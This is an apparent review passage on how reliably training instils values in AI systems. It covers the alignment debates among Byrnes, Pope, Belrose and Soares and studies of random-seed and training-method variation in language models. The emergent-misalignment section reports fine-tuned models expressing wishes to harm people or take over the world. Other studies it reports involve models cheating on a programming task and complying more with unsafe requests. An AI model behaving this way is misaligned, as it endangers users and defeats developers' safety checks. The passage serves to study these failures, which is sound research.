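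He also questioned whether developers are copying the innate drives. Companies commonly train chatbots with human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. That feedback reflects adult tastes, not the rewards from which those tastes developed. The innate basis of laughter, for example, may involve hormones and signals deep in the brain, and it has little in common with what an adult finds funny. Human feedback might still work well, but if it doesn't copy the innate drives, their reliability in people is no evidence that it will.

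In the comments on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Belrose replied that the phrase about the innate reward system means only that developers directly update an AI system's circuits, which would be true of many designs. She was also less worried than Byrnes about systems that keep learning after their release, because developers can let a system learn in various test environments and see how it changes.

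Byrnes expects that kind of learning to go on for years. In the same discussion, he imagines that employers could clone an adult. They would probably choose a capable generalist and let each copy learn its own job, because no existing expert would have the exact mix of skills each job needs. AI systems might work the same way. The copies would begin with identical values, so their value spread would be zero, but a test at the start would be a poor guide to how much their values differed after several years in different jobs.

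The human evidence supports part of Belrose and Pope's claim. Rewards that people share could explain why nearly every society approves of cooperation and why people in most countries rank benevolence far above power. But identical twins raised together still differ on how much weight to give such values. So innate rewards seem to produce broad motives much more reliably than precise priorities.

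### Soares on human kindness

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that AI would not easily become kind. He was answering people who hoped that any mind would come to care about others if it grew up among them and they rewarded it for playing fair. His first objection was that kindness, which helped our ancestors win allies, is only one way to win them. A mind could also do so by always keeping its promises or making its intentions easy to check, without caring about anyone.

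His second objection is that people differ from other possible minds in the details of their kindness: how long their patience lasts, which kinds of cheating they notice, and how much of a friend's goals they adopt as their own. If another mind differed in all these details, people might not recognise the result as kindness.

Empathy may also depend on how human brains happen to work. Soares finds it plausible that people understand others with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves. If so, imagining someone else's pain can trigger something like pain. An AI system with a different design might understand a person's pain without feeling anything like it.

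Finally, Soares worries about how a mind might change its values when it examines them. Suppose an AI system notices that it is kind to people it can see and indifferent to people far away. It could resolve the conflict by extending its kindness to everyone, or by deciding that the kindness was a mistake. A small difference in how it reasons could determine which it chooses. Soares points out that people also change in this way. Someone who enjoys mocking opponents may have a slight doubt about it and may eventually stop because of that doubt, even though the enjoyment was stronger.

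In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (December 2023), Soares made a more practical point, that developers can have all of a model's weights without understanding what goes on inside it. Pope replied in the comments that this missed the argument, because direct optimisation gives better control even to someone who has no idea how the system works. Both can be right, since a developer may be able to change what a system does without being able to check why it does it.

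Studies of human families can't settle whether Soares is right about other kinds of minds, because every person in them has a human brain. They do show that kindness varies even among people. Miller lists callousness towards others' suffering among the traits with a heritable component, and one commenter on Byrnes's reply observed that some people become sociopaths after a normal upbringing. If ordinary genetic differences within one species can make some people callous, a larger difference in design could plausibly have a larger effect. But this also fits Belrose and Pope's view, because developers would choose the AI's design.

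Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, made the broader case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They return to the comparison with evolution and add the example of people's taste for calorie-free sweeteners. They argue that what an AI system ends up wanting will be related to its training in similarly complicated ways, which its developers can't predict. Turner had already rejected the comparison with evolution in 2022.

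Byrnes takes a position between the two camps. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he traces much of human sociality to an innate drive he calls Approval Reward, which makes other people's approval feel good. He thinks this explains why people find it natural that most people aren't ruthless. It would be a mistake to expect the same of an AI system that lacks the drive. But he also treats human drives as a possible model for AI. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he reasons that if people can bring about a good future, then sufficiently human-like AI systems probably can too. He says the question of which code would give them good motives is still unsolved.

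### Whether small differences in values would be disastrous

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the pessimists' reasoning to people. Yudkowsky had long argued that value is fragile. If a powerful AI system had nearly all human values but no sense of boredom, for instance, it might fill the future with endless repetitions of one pleasant moment. On this view, a small error in an AI system's values could ruin everything once the system is powerful enough to achieve its goals exactly. Carlsmith argued that people's values differ too, so if small differences are that dangerous, people are also misaligned with each other, and someone who gained the same power might build a future that others would find almost worthless.

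Even identical twins who grew up together differ in their values, so if any real difference in values is enough for disaster, no one could safely give their own twin control over the future.

One answer is that people would agree if they knew more and thought longer. Yudkowsky has argued that humans share their basic psychological machinery, so much of their disagreement might come from mistakes. Twin studies can't test this, since they measure what people value now. But the argument's own standard requires that agreement to be almost exact.

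Another answer is that small differences in values usually aren't disastrous. In 2022 Turner imagined a version of himself whose innate rewards for spiders and for small fluffy animals had been swapped. He expected to get along with this other self, since they could agree to put rabbits in one part of the galaxy and spiders in another, and neither would want to fill all of it. A critic of Pope's similar arguments was less hopeful about repeating the process that produced human values. Two runs might produce values that work equally well in ordinary life, yet someone with one set of values might rate the other's ideal world very low. Because people also shape their own surroundings, an early difference could grow.

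The damage from a difference in values depends on how each person's values combine. Suppose two sisters, Ann and Beth, care about beauty and knowledge. Ann gives beauty a weight of 0.55 and knowledge 0.45, and Beth does the reverse. Ann gets control of all the world's resources.

- If each extra unit of a good is worth as much as the last, Ann spends everything on beauty. Beth gets 82 per cent of the value she could have got by choosing for herself (0.45 / 0.55).
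- If each good matters less the more of it there is, in proportion to its square root, Ann spends about 60 per cent on beauty and the rest on knowledge. Beth gets 98 per cent.
- If Ann spends everything on beauty but Beth thinks that beauty without knowledge is worthless, Beth gets nothing.

The sisters could give almost the same ratings on a values questionnaire in all three cases. So the twin studies show that people with a shared upbringing differ, but the size of the difference doesn't show whether it would matter under strong optimisation. To find out, researchers would have to ask people about extreme trade-offs, such as whether they would accept a world with no knowledge.

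Power also affects the outcome. Turner's two selves can divide the galaxy because each has something to bargain with. In the third case, Beth's values would not help her unless Ann cared about her or needed her cooperation. People have mostly depended on each other, so human history offers little evidence about how one sister would treat the other if she did not need her.

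## Language models trained more than once on the same data

Byrnes, Belrose and Pope disagreed about how reliably a training process produces the motives its designers want. Researchers can test part of that question by training a language model twice on the same data and changing only the random seed. If the two models behave differently, the difference can't come from the data, the architecture or the reward function. Most of these experiments measure behaviour related to values, such as stereotyping, biased decisions and willingness to help with harmful requests, and few measure values in Schwartz's sense.

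### What the seed changes

The seed fixes a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. The order matters because each training step adjusts the weights that the previous step produced.

The seed can also change the training text slightly. The Pythia models, a family of language models with public data and weights, are trained on sequences of 2,049 tokens (words or pieces of words). The training program shuffles the documents before it joins them and cuts them into sequences, so two runs with different seeds use the same documents but cut and combine them differently.

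The seed affects less in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Every run starts from the same pretrained weights, so the seed determines only the order of the examples and the starting values of any added weights. Many of the studies below use LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. Reinforcement learning adds more randomness because the model learns from its own randomly sampled answers.

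Repeating all of training is like raising identical twins together. Repeating only fine-tuning is a different experiment, closer to Byrnes's cloned adults, because both runs start from the same pretrained model, just as the clones start out identical.

### Fifty pretraining runs

For *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new Pythia models, nine at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters (adjustable weights). With the five original models, that made ten runs per size, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens.

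Models of the same size answered about the same proportion of multiple-choice questions correctly. Only two of the fifty runs were outliers. Both were models with 410 million parameters whose prediction error jumped suddenly during training. Tests for information about grammar, names and sentiment in the models' internal states also gave similar results across random seeds.

The models agreed much less on individual questions. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the matches that guessing would produce:

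κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On two science tests, κ was about 0.5 at the end of training. If each question has four options and the models choose each equally often, two models would agree by chance on 25 per cent of questions. A κ of 0.5 then means that they give the same answer to 62.5 per cent.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from guessing. When a small model gives two options nearly the same probability, a slight difference in its weights can change which one it picks. More capable models would agree more because they would answer more questions correctly. Two models that each get 95 per cent right must agree on at least 90 per cent. Questions about values often have no correct answer, so greater capability might not increase agreement on them as much.

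The models agreed most near step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, when κ was about 0.7. By step 10,000, κ had fallen to 0.5, although the models had improved. A model's final answers agreed with its own answers at step 10,000 only about as well as they agreed with the final answers of another run.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, looked more closely at this rise and fall. They used five of the ten runs at each size and compared the probabilities that different runs gave to every possible next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If one model gives token w the probability P(w) and another gives it Q(w), the divergence is:

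D = Σ P(w) × ln(P(w) / Q(w))

The sum covers all tokens, and D is zero if the models make identical predictions. Suppose two models complete "A good friend is" with either "loyal" or "honest". If one gives them probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 and the other does the reverse, D is 0.08. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10, again reversed, D is 1.76.

Up to about step 16, all the models gave every token nearly the same probability. They then quickly became more alike until step 256, by which time they had learned how often each token occurs but made little use of context. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they began to use context and diverged sharply. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again. The smallest models hardly did, and ended training about as different from one another as when they started.

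Each model got better at predicting the same text even as the models became less like each other.

The larger models moved back towards agreement, which suggests that a much larger model might depend less on its seed. But the trend covers only five sizes, all tiny by current standards. Fehlauer and colleagues also included one of the two outlying runs among their five at 410 million parameters, which may have made models of that size look less alike than they usually are.

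The models also converged much more on common words and on grammatical words such as "the" and "of" than on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they ended training further apart than they started. A moral judgement usually depends on words such as "cruel" or "loyal", so a measure that averages over all words could make two models' values look closer than they are.

The random seed sometimes determines whether a model learns a skill at all. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested the ten runs at each Pythia size on continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this, while others of the same size did. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned it, but suddenly and at different points in training.

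An average over seeds is misleading when runs divide into successes and failures. If six runs solve a task perfectly and four fail completely, the average score of 60 per cent describes none of them. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports this kind of divide and finds that a gradual rise in the chance of success can look like a sudden jump as models get larger. These results concern skills, and values may not behave the same way, but they show that runs can differ in kind as well as degree.

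### Stereotypes and cognitive biases

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the ten 410-million-parameter runs to study stereotypes. They gave the models pairs of sentences that differed in a word or two, such as one calling the people of a country lazy and one calling them diligent. Each model's score was the percentage of pairs in which it assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence.

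In every run, the score rose early in training and then levelled off. On one set of sentence pairs, the ten models' final scores spanned only 3.94 percentage points, but their scores on the subset about physical appearance stereotypes spanned 19.44 points.

Small categories give more variable scores, so that contrast doesn't necessarily mean that stereotypes about appearance depend more on the seed. If ten models each chose the stereotyped sentence independently and at random, with a 60 per cent chance on every pair, their scores would typically span about 4 points on 1,500 pairs and about 18 points on 70 pairs. Some categories in the study have fewer than 100 pairs, so their size could explain most of the contrast. Van der Wal and colleagues' scores for gender bias also varied a lot between seeds, and they suspected that small and poorly written tests were the cause.

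A developer couldn't solve the problem by picking a good seed, because the run with the least stereotyping on one test was not the best on another, and the ranking of the runs kept changing during training.

Variation between seeds also helps in judging the effect of data. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 mixtures of training text, training a single one-billion-parameter model on each. On a second stereotype test, a model trained on one collection of text scored 60.97 per cent and a model trained on another scored 61.92. The ten seeds had a standard deviation of 0.84 points on that test, so two runs on identical data would differ by about 0.95 points on average. If the seed matters as much in the larger models, the gap between the two collections is no bigger than the average gap between two runs on the same data.

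*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgement. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects an estimate. To test for it, the researchers asked a model what share of a budget to allocate, then asked again after mentioning 74 per cent. The difference between the answers gave a score from −1 to 1, where 0 meant no bias.

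Researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, with three random seeds each. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than general-knowledge test scores did. Some biases hardly changed, while others were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another.

Averaging the three seeds recovered part of the pattern. The averaged scores correlated with those of the developers' own fine-tuned versions at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The developers used a fuller kind of fine-tuning, so the correlations would probably have been below 1 even with many more seeds.

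Itzhak and colleagues then tested whether a model's biases come more from pretraining or from its instruction data, the examples that teach it to follow requests. They fine-tuned each pretrained model on its own instruction data and on the other model's, again with three seeds, and treated each finished model's 32 scores as a point in space. On average, models with the same pretraining were 89 per cent as far apart as models with different pretraining, while models with the same instruction data were 96 per cent as far apart as models with different instruction data. Pretraining therefore mattered more, although sharing either one did not make the models very close.

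The same grouping appeared in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had fine-tuned without LoRA. But OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in pretraining text, so the experiment doesn't show that the text caused the difference. The result fits the view that fine-tuning mostly adjusts tendencies a model already has, at least when the fine-tuning is fairly light.

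### Repeating only the fine-tuning

A fine-tuning effect often has the same direction across seeds even when its size varies. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model and a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on ordinary, harmless instructions, using five seeds for each. They then tested the models with 440 unsafe requests. Every fine-tuned model complied with substantially more of them than the original had.

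In the most extreme case, one seed gave a compliance rate of 73 per cent and another gave 82 per cent, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of that gap came from the random sampling of answers, which made even a single model's results differ when it was tested again. A developer who trained only once would still have correctly concluded that fine-tuning had made the model less safe, but could have misjudged the size of the effect by several percentage points.

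*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a larger model. Han fine-tuned the model on 519 examples to write shorter Korean answers without lists or headings. The examples were not meant to change how it treated social groups. Han then gave it 8,139 questions that invited a stereotype but didn't contain enough information to answer, so the correct response was to say the answer was unknown.

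With three seeds, the share of stereotyped answers rose by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points. The largest increase was 2.2 times the smallest, and it was the only one clearly distinguishable from zero after Han accounted for shared wording among many of the questions. The comparison with a control is stronger evidence. When Han fine-tuned the model on the original long answers to the same prompts, stereotyping fell with all three seeds, by 1.17 to 1.30 points.

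Testing noise does not explain the variation between seeds, because when Han tested one finished model twice on the same equipment, its score changed by only 0.013 points.

Most of the increase came from the model answering more often. Before the fine-tuning, it answered about 19 per cent of the questions, and about 86 per cent of those answers were stereotyped. Afterwards it answered slightly more of the questions, while the stereotyped proportion hardly changed. The model may therefore have become less cautious without becoming more prejudiced. Han doesn't claim that its underlying preferences stayed the same, because the models answered different sets of questions.

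Training on one version of the data had no consistent effect on how often the model answered questions. The answers in this version were short but kept their expressions of doubt and clarifying questions. Across three seeds, the share of questions that the model answered changed by −0.64, +1.71 and −2.52 percentage points. With only one seed, a researcher could have concluded that this training makes a model answer more questions or fewer, depending on the seed.

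*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) provides a test closer to values. It repeated its experiments on political party with three seeds, using three models and five sequences of training stages. The typical standard deviation across seeds in the agreement scores ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the sequence. The scores varied least after a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, so the seed's effect depends partly on the training method.

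### Emergent misalignment

The seed matters most in emergent misalignment, where it can determine whether a model passes a safety test. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Some answers expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world, although the training examples contained no such statements.

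OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, with three seeds for each dataset. Wrong advice on each subject produced broad misalignment, while correct advice didn't. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples reversed the misalignment.

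The effect is less dependable in other models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, using two seeds for each. The study fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code as a control, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. The models then completed 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. One model's secure-code copy wrote about ending the friendship, while its insecure-code copy wrote about confronting the person with a gun.

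Another language model rated each completion's alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the copy that learned from insecure code scored, for the five models that showed a statistically significant effect at least once.

| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
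| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only two of the 12 models became significantly misaligned with both seeds. Three did so with one seed only, and seven with neither.

The three mixed results look less random in the table than in that count. All the differences are positive, so the second seed may have strengthened an effect already present with the first. The second seed also gave the larger effect in all five models, which could be a coincidence or could be because it put the training examples in an order that favours misalignment.

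Two runs with different seeds are too few to show that a model cannot become misaligned. If a model became misaligned in 30 per cent of runs, there would be a 49 per cent chance (0.70 × 0.70) that neither of two runs showed it. Some of the seven unaffected models could therefore become misaligned in a third or fourth run.

Larger models were more susceptible in Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment. Both consistently affected models had more than 200 billion parameters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship with size across eight open models and 13 datasets. But it used only one seed for each combination of model and dataset, so chance differences between runs could have hidden a relationship. The two studies also tested different models and measured misalignment differently. If Schreiber and Goldstein are right,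 experiments on small models will understate this danger.

The seed also affected when misalignment appeared in Qwen3-235B, where the last safe point was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. In DeepSeek-V3.1, it was step 8 of 40 with both seeds, and by then the model had learned at least 93 per cent of the coding task. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early, which avoided misalignment in all seven affected runs and kept an average of 93 per cent of what the models had learned. But a developer who found the safe point in one Qwen run and stopped the next run at the same step could have stopped too late, so each run needs its own checks.

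Other research suggests that emergent misalignment depends on training details that seem unrelated to ethics. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, changed the form of several datasets but kept their content. For example, they rewrote conversations containing bad medical advice as computer code. Changing the form reduced misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average.

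Li and colleagues could also predict which questions would draw malicious answers. Before fine-tuning, they recorded a model's internal activity on the training examples and on each test question. The closer the activity on a question was to the activity on the training examples, the more malicious the model's later answer tended to be (an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice). Training on bad advice therefore seems to make a model worse in some situations than in others.

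*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of the training answers can mislead researchers. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. As few as 40 safe examples seemed to cure the model, which then seemed to resist the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round misaligned the model again. This result is a reason to be cautious about quick cures, but it comes from one model and doesn't refute the reversal Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

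Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that models that learned the bad examples more thoroughly, as measured by lower error on the narrow training data, usually became more misaligned elsewhere. They then tried different schedules for changing the size of the training steps during a run, but none let a model learn the bad financial advice without becoming broadly harmful. Some runs looked better at first, but the differences shrank as the researchers collected more answers.

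Zhang and colleagues' result suggests that training can take different routes to much the same overall level of misalignment. This is compatible with the strong effect of the seed in Schreiber and Goldstein's study. There, the seed determined whether a result was significant mostly in models where the measured effect was weak, because a small change matters more near the threshold for significance. Zhang and colleagues studied a case in which the effect was already strong.

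### When averages repeat but answers don't

Two runs can have nearly the same average score and still behave differently on most questions. Suppose a safety test has 400 questions, and on each one the seed raises or lowers a model's chance of refusing by a random amount with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Two runs would then typically differ by about 23 points on each question. Most of these differences would cancel out over the whole test, so the two average refusal rates would differ by only about one point (23 / √400).

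The same arithmetic explains how countries can have similar average values while neighbours within each country disagree, and how the Pythia models could have nearly equal accuracy but only moderate agreement on individual questions.

Models that share more of their training seem to have more similar patterns of responses across questions. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) used a design like that of a twin study to compare refusal patterns in models with at most one billion parameters. The patterns correlated at 0.984 between models that shared a pretraining run and at 0.811 between models that shared only the pretraining data.

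Li and colleagues' results may explain why patterns might recur when only the fine-tuning is repeated. They based their predictions on the pretrained model and the training examples, which are the same for every fine-tuning seed. Two fine-tuning runs should therefore tend to produce errors on the same kinds of question, even if one produces more of them. Models from two pretraining runs may represent the same question differently, which would give fine-tuning a different starting point. Li and colleagues didn't compare seeds in this way, so this is a conjecture.

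How far these findings apply to current chatbots is uncertain, because the evidence on repeated pretraining comes from small models. The results across seeds on accuracy, word predictions, number sequences and stereotypes all come from models with at most 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a larger set of ten seven-billion-parameter models that Madaan and colleagues trained in 2024, but the intermediate versions of those models were not public. Studies that repeat only the fine-tuning use much larger models, with up to 671 billion parameters in work on emergent misalignment, because fine-tuning costs far less.

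Two runs can have the same average refusal rate but fail on different requests, which matters when a developer tests one run and releases another. Suppose two runs each refuse 95 per cent of 1,000 harmful requests, so each complies with 50. If their failures were independent, only two or three of those requests would be the same. In practice the overlap would be larger, because some requests are harder to recognise as harmful than others. But a developer who fixed all 50 failures in the first run could still leave many of the second run's failures unfixed.

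## Language models trained by different methods and developers

Two companies that want the same kind of chatbot will rarely train it the same way. They may use similar web text and similar examples of good answers, but one may train the model to imitate the examples while the other rewards it for answers that people like. Researchers can isolate the effect of the training method by changing it and keeping the data fixed. They learn less about causes from comparing finished models from different companies, because the models differ in many ways at once, but this comparison covers the systems people actually use.

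### Five ways of learning the same opinions

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, published in October 2026, Yang Liu and colleagues varied both the opinions they trained models on and the training method. They used Pew Research Center survey questions that majorities of two groups of Americans answered in opposite ways. Democrats and Republicans were one pair, with 200 such questions. The researchers also compared college graduates with people who had no education beyond high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They trained models on half of the questions, each reworded in 25 ways, and kept the other half for testing.

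For each pair of groups, they made eleven sets of training data, in which the first group's answers made up 0, 10, 20 per cent and so on up to 100 per cent. They trained three base models (pretrained models without any post-training) called Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, using three methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT):** the model sees a question with one group's answer and learns to predict that answer.
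- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO):** the model sees both groups' answers, with one labelled as better, and learns to make that one more probable relative to the other.
- **Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO):** the model produces eight answers of its own, and a program rewards those that match a target answer. This is a form of reinforcement learning.

Every model started with SFT, because base models first had to learn to reply with an option number. Some stopped there, while others went on to DPO, GRPO, or both in either order, for a total of five training paths. In the main experiment, only the last stage used the mixture under test, and any earlier stage used equal numbers of both groups' answers.

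The researchers then counted how many of a model's answers matched each group's majority answer, n₁ for the first group and n₂ for the second:

agreement score = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

A score of 0.50 means that the model sides with each group equally often. When Democratic answers made up 60 per cent of the SFT data, Llama's agreement score was 0.72, so it sided with Democrats on about 72 of the 100 questions covered in training. It leaned 0.12 further towards the Democrats than its data did, a difference the researchers call amplification. With 40 per cent Democratic answers, the score was 0.26, an amplification of 0.14 towards the Republicans.

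The table gives the average amplification on the political questions covered in training.

| Training path | Llama | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The typical standard deviation between seeds was 0.012 to 0.076. Llama's amplification was 0.18 when training ended with DPO and zero when GRPO followed DPO, a gap too large to be explained by the choice of seed. In Qwen, the two paths that ended with GRPO differed by only 0.04, a difference that another seed could easily reverse.

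The training also affected the models' answers to political questions outside the training data, but less strongly. When the models reasoned before answering, their agreement scores stayed close to the proportions in that data.

### Why the methods leave different values

SFT teaches a model to match percentages, so if 60 per cent of the answers to a question are Democratic, the model should ideally give the Democratic answer a probability of 0.60. But the researchers recorded only each model's most probable answer, so a model that had learned the percentages perfectly would be recorded as choosing the Democratic answer every time. When Liu and colleagues compared the full probabilities instead, amplification shrank most for SFT, though it didn't disappear.

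DPO changes the probabilities themselves. Let p be the fraction of comparisons in which the Democratic answer counts as better, and let the odds be the probability of the Democratic answer divided by that of the Republican one. If training continued until the DPO loss could fall no further, the result would be:

new odds = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

The developer chooses β, which controls how far the model can move from its starting point. Liu and colleagues set it to 0.1, so the formula raises p / (1 − p) to the tenth power. With 60 per cent Democratic answers, a model that started at even odds would favour the Democratic answer by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. Real training stops well before this limit but moves the model in the same direction.

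The old odds in the formula also explain why some early preferences resist later training. Suppose a model starts out favouring the Republican answer by 1,000 to 1. Balanced data would leave those odds unchanged. Data that are 60 per cent Democratic would reduce them to 17 to 1, and 70 per cent would be enough to reverse the preference. The experiment gave a similar result. After SFT on Republican answers alone, Llama still sided with Republicans when DPO used 60 per cent Democratic answers, became roughly neutral at 70 per cent, and sided with Democrats from 80 per cent.

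GRPO has more trouble with a strong early preference, because it can only reinforce answers that the model already produces. It compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of eight answers. If all eight choose the same option, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. A model with a 1 per cent chance of giving the Democratic answer will give it at least once in only about 8 per cent of groups (1 − 0.99⁸). After SFT on Republican answers alone, Llama continued to side with Republicans even when GRPO rewarded only Democratic answers.

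A second round of SFT shows the model the missing answers directly, so roughly balanced data removed every early preference that the researchers tested. DPO followed by GRPO was the worst path for removing them, as 4 of Llama's 11 starting points, 5 of Qwen's and 8 of OLMo's never reached equal agreement, whatever mixture the last stage used. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO made the models so confident that their eight answers hardly varied, which left GRPO few differences to learn from. That would also explain why this path amplified new opinions least.

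An early preference can matter even after later training has reversed it. The researchers took Llama models that sided with Democrats after two stages of training, then removed half of the change from the second stage. Models that had sided with Democrats since the first stage switched to the Republican answer on 1 per cent of the questions where they had given the Democratic answer. Models that had sided with Republicans after the first stage switched on 59 per cent. Two models can therefore get the same score on a values test but differ greatly in how easily their values revert.

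When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, the effect of the training mixture mostly reversed too, which casts serious doubt on whether these models learned opinions at all. The options run along a scale, for example from "very harmful" to "very helpful", so a model could have learned to favour high or low option numbers instead. The experiment is good evidence that the methods pass on a lopsided preference differently, but much weaker evidence about political values.

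### Opinions in written answers

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, avoided the problem of option numbers by having models write their answers. They asked Llama and Qwen models 550 questions, such as whether to stop immigration, across 11 topics. GPT-4o then classified each answer's stance on the issue as supportive, opposed or neutral.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' positions quickly, and the direction depended on the data. The WildChat dataset contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, which tends to avoid taking sides. Training a small Llama model on it raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38 within the first 9 per cent of training. Training on Alpaca, a dataset of machine-written tasks and answers, raised the probability of an answer in favour of immigration by 0.15. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions,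 not to hold particular views on immigration.

Later training on two popular sets of human or AI preferences hardly changed these positions, because the better and worse answers in those sets differed mostly in style. Bhatia and colleagues therefore made 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite sides, and trained the small Llama model on them with each of three methods. When the answer supporting immigration was labeled as better, the model's probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.53 with DPO, by 0.15 with a variant called SimPO, and not at all with PPO, an older form of reinforcement learning.

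PPO penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, and weakening that penalty allowed larger changes. SimPO stops increasing the better answer's lead once it reaches a set margin. DPO greatly strengthened a position the model already held but moved the model only part of the way towards the opposite position, roughly as the odds formula predicts.

SFT also seems to matter most in at least one family of commercial models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) tested versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that received only SFT after pretraining. These models behaved much like the released versions in ethical dilemmas, in refusing harmful requests, and in how often they cheated on a programming task. The researchers had not expected this and don't claim that it holds for other companies' models. If it did, two companies with similar SFT data could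 end up with similar models even if they used quite different reinforcement learning.

### How alike different companies' models are

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compared the preferences of 23 models from several developers. They listed 500 outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. From the choices they estimated a utility for every outcome, a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. Their method treats each utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², so the probability that a model prefers x to y is:

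P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the gap between the two means into a probability, which is 0.50 when the means are equal.

The utilities of more capable models resembled one another much more than those of weaker models did. Most models also had very similar, left-leaning preferences on a separate list of 150 US policies. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the models converge because they learn from overlapping text, but didn't test this.

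Part of the trend could come from differences in reliability, as in twin studies, because weaker models gave less consistent answers. If two models' true preferences correlated at 0.80 and each model's utilities had a reliability of 0.50, the measured correlation would be only 0.40. At a reliability of 0.95 it would be 0.76, even though the true preferences were no more similar.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, and that their metaphors for time fall into two groups. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found no such division. They also objected that the earlier paper used the similarity between answers to unrelated requests as its baseline. Any two poems about the sea resemble each other more than a poem resembles a recipe. Some similarity between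 models remained with a stricter baseline, but much of the original effect came from the models answering the same request.

One-word answers avoid this difficulty because they either match or don't. *The One-Word Census* (2026) gave 105 models from more than twenty developers 96 requests that each had many equally good answers. For one request, "oak" made up 95 per cent of all answers. Even models that avoided the usual answer tended to choose the same alternative. For example, 91 per cent of the condiments named other than ketchup were mustard.

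*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) also found that current models agree with one another more than people do about which sentences to pick out of a text. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, from rival companies, had an agreement score of 0.203, about five times that of two human readers. GPT-5.4's agreement with its own second attempt was only 0.272. Two models from 2024 scored 0.056, and two from 2026 scored 0.178, so the similarity seems to be increasing.

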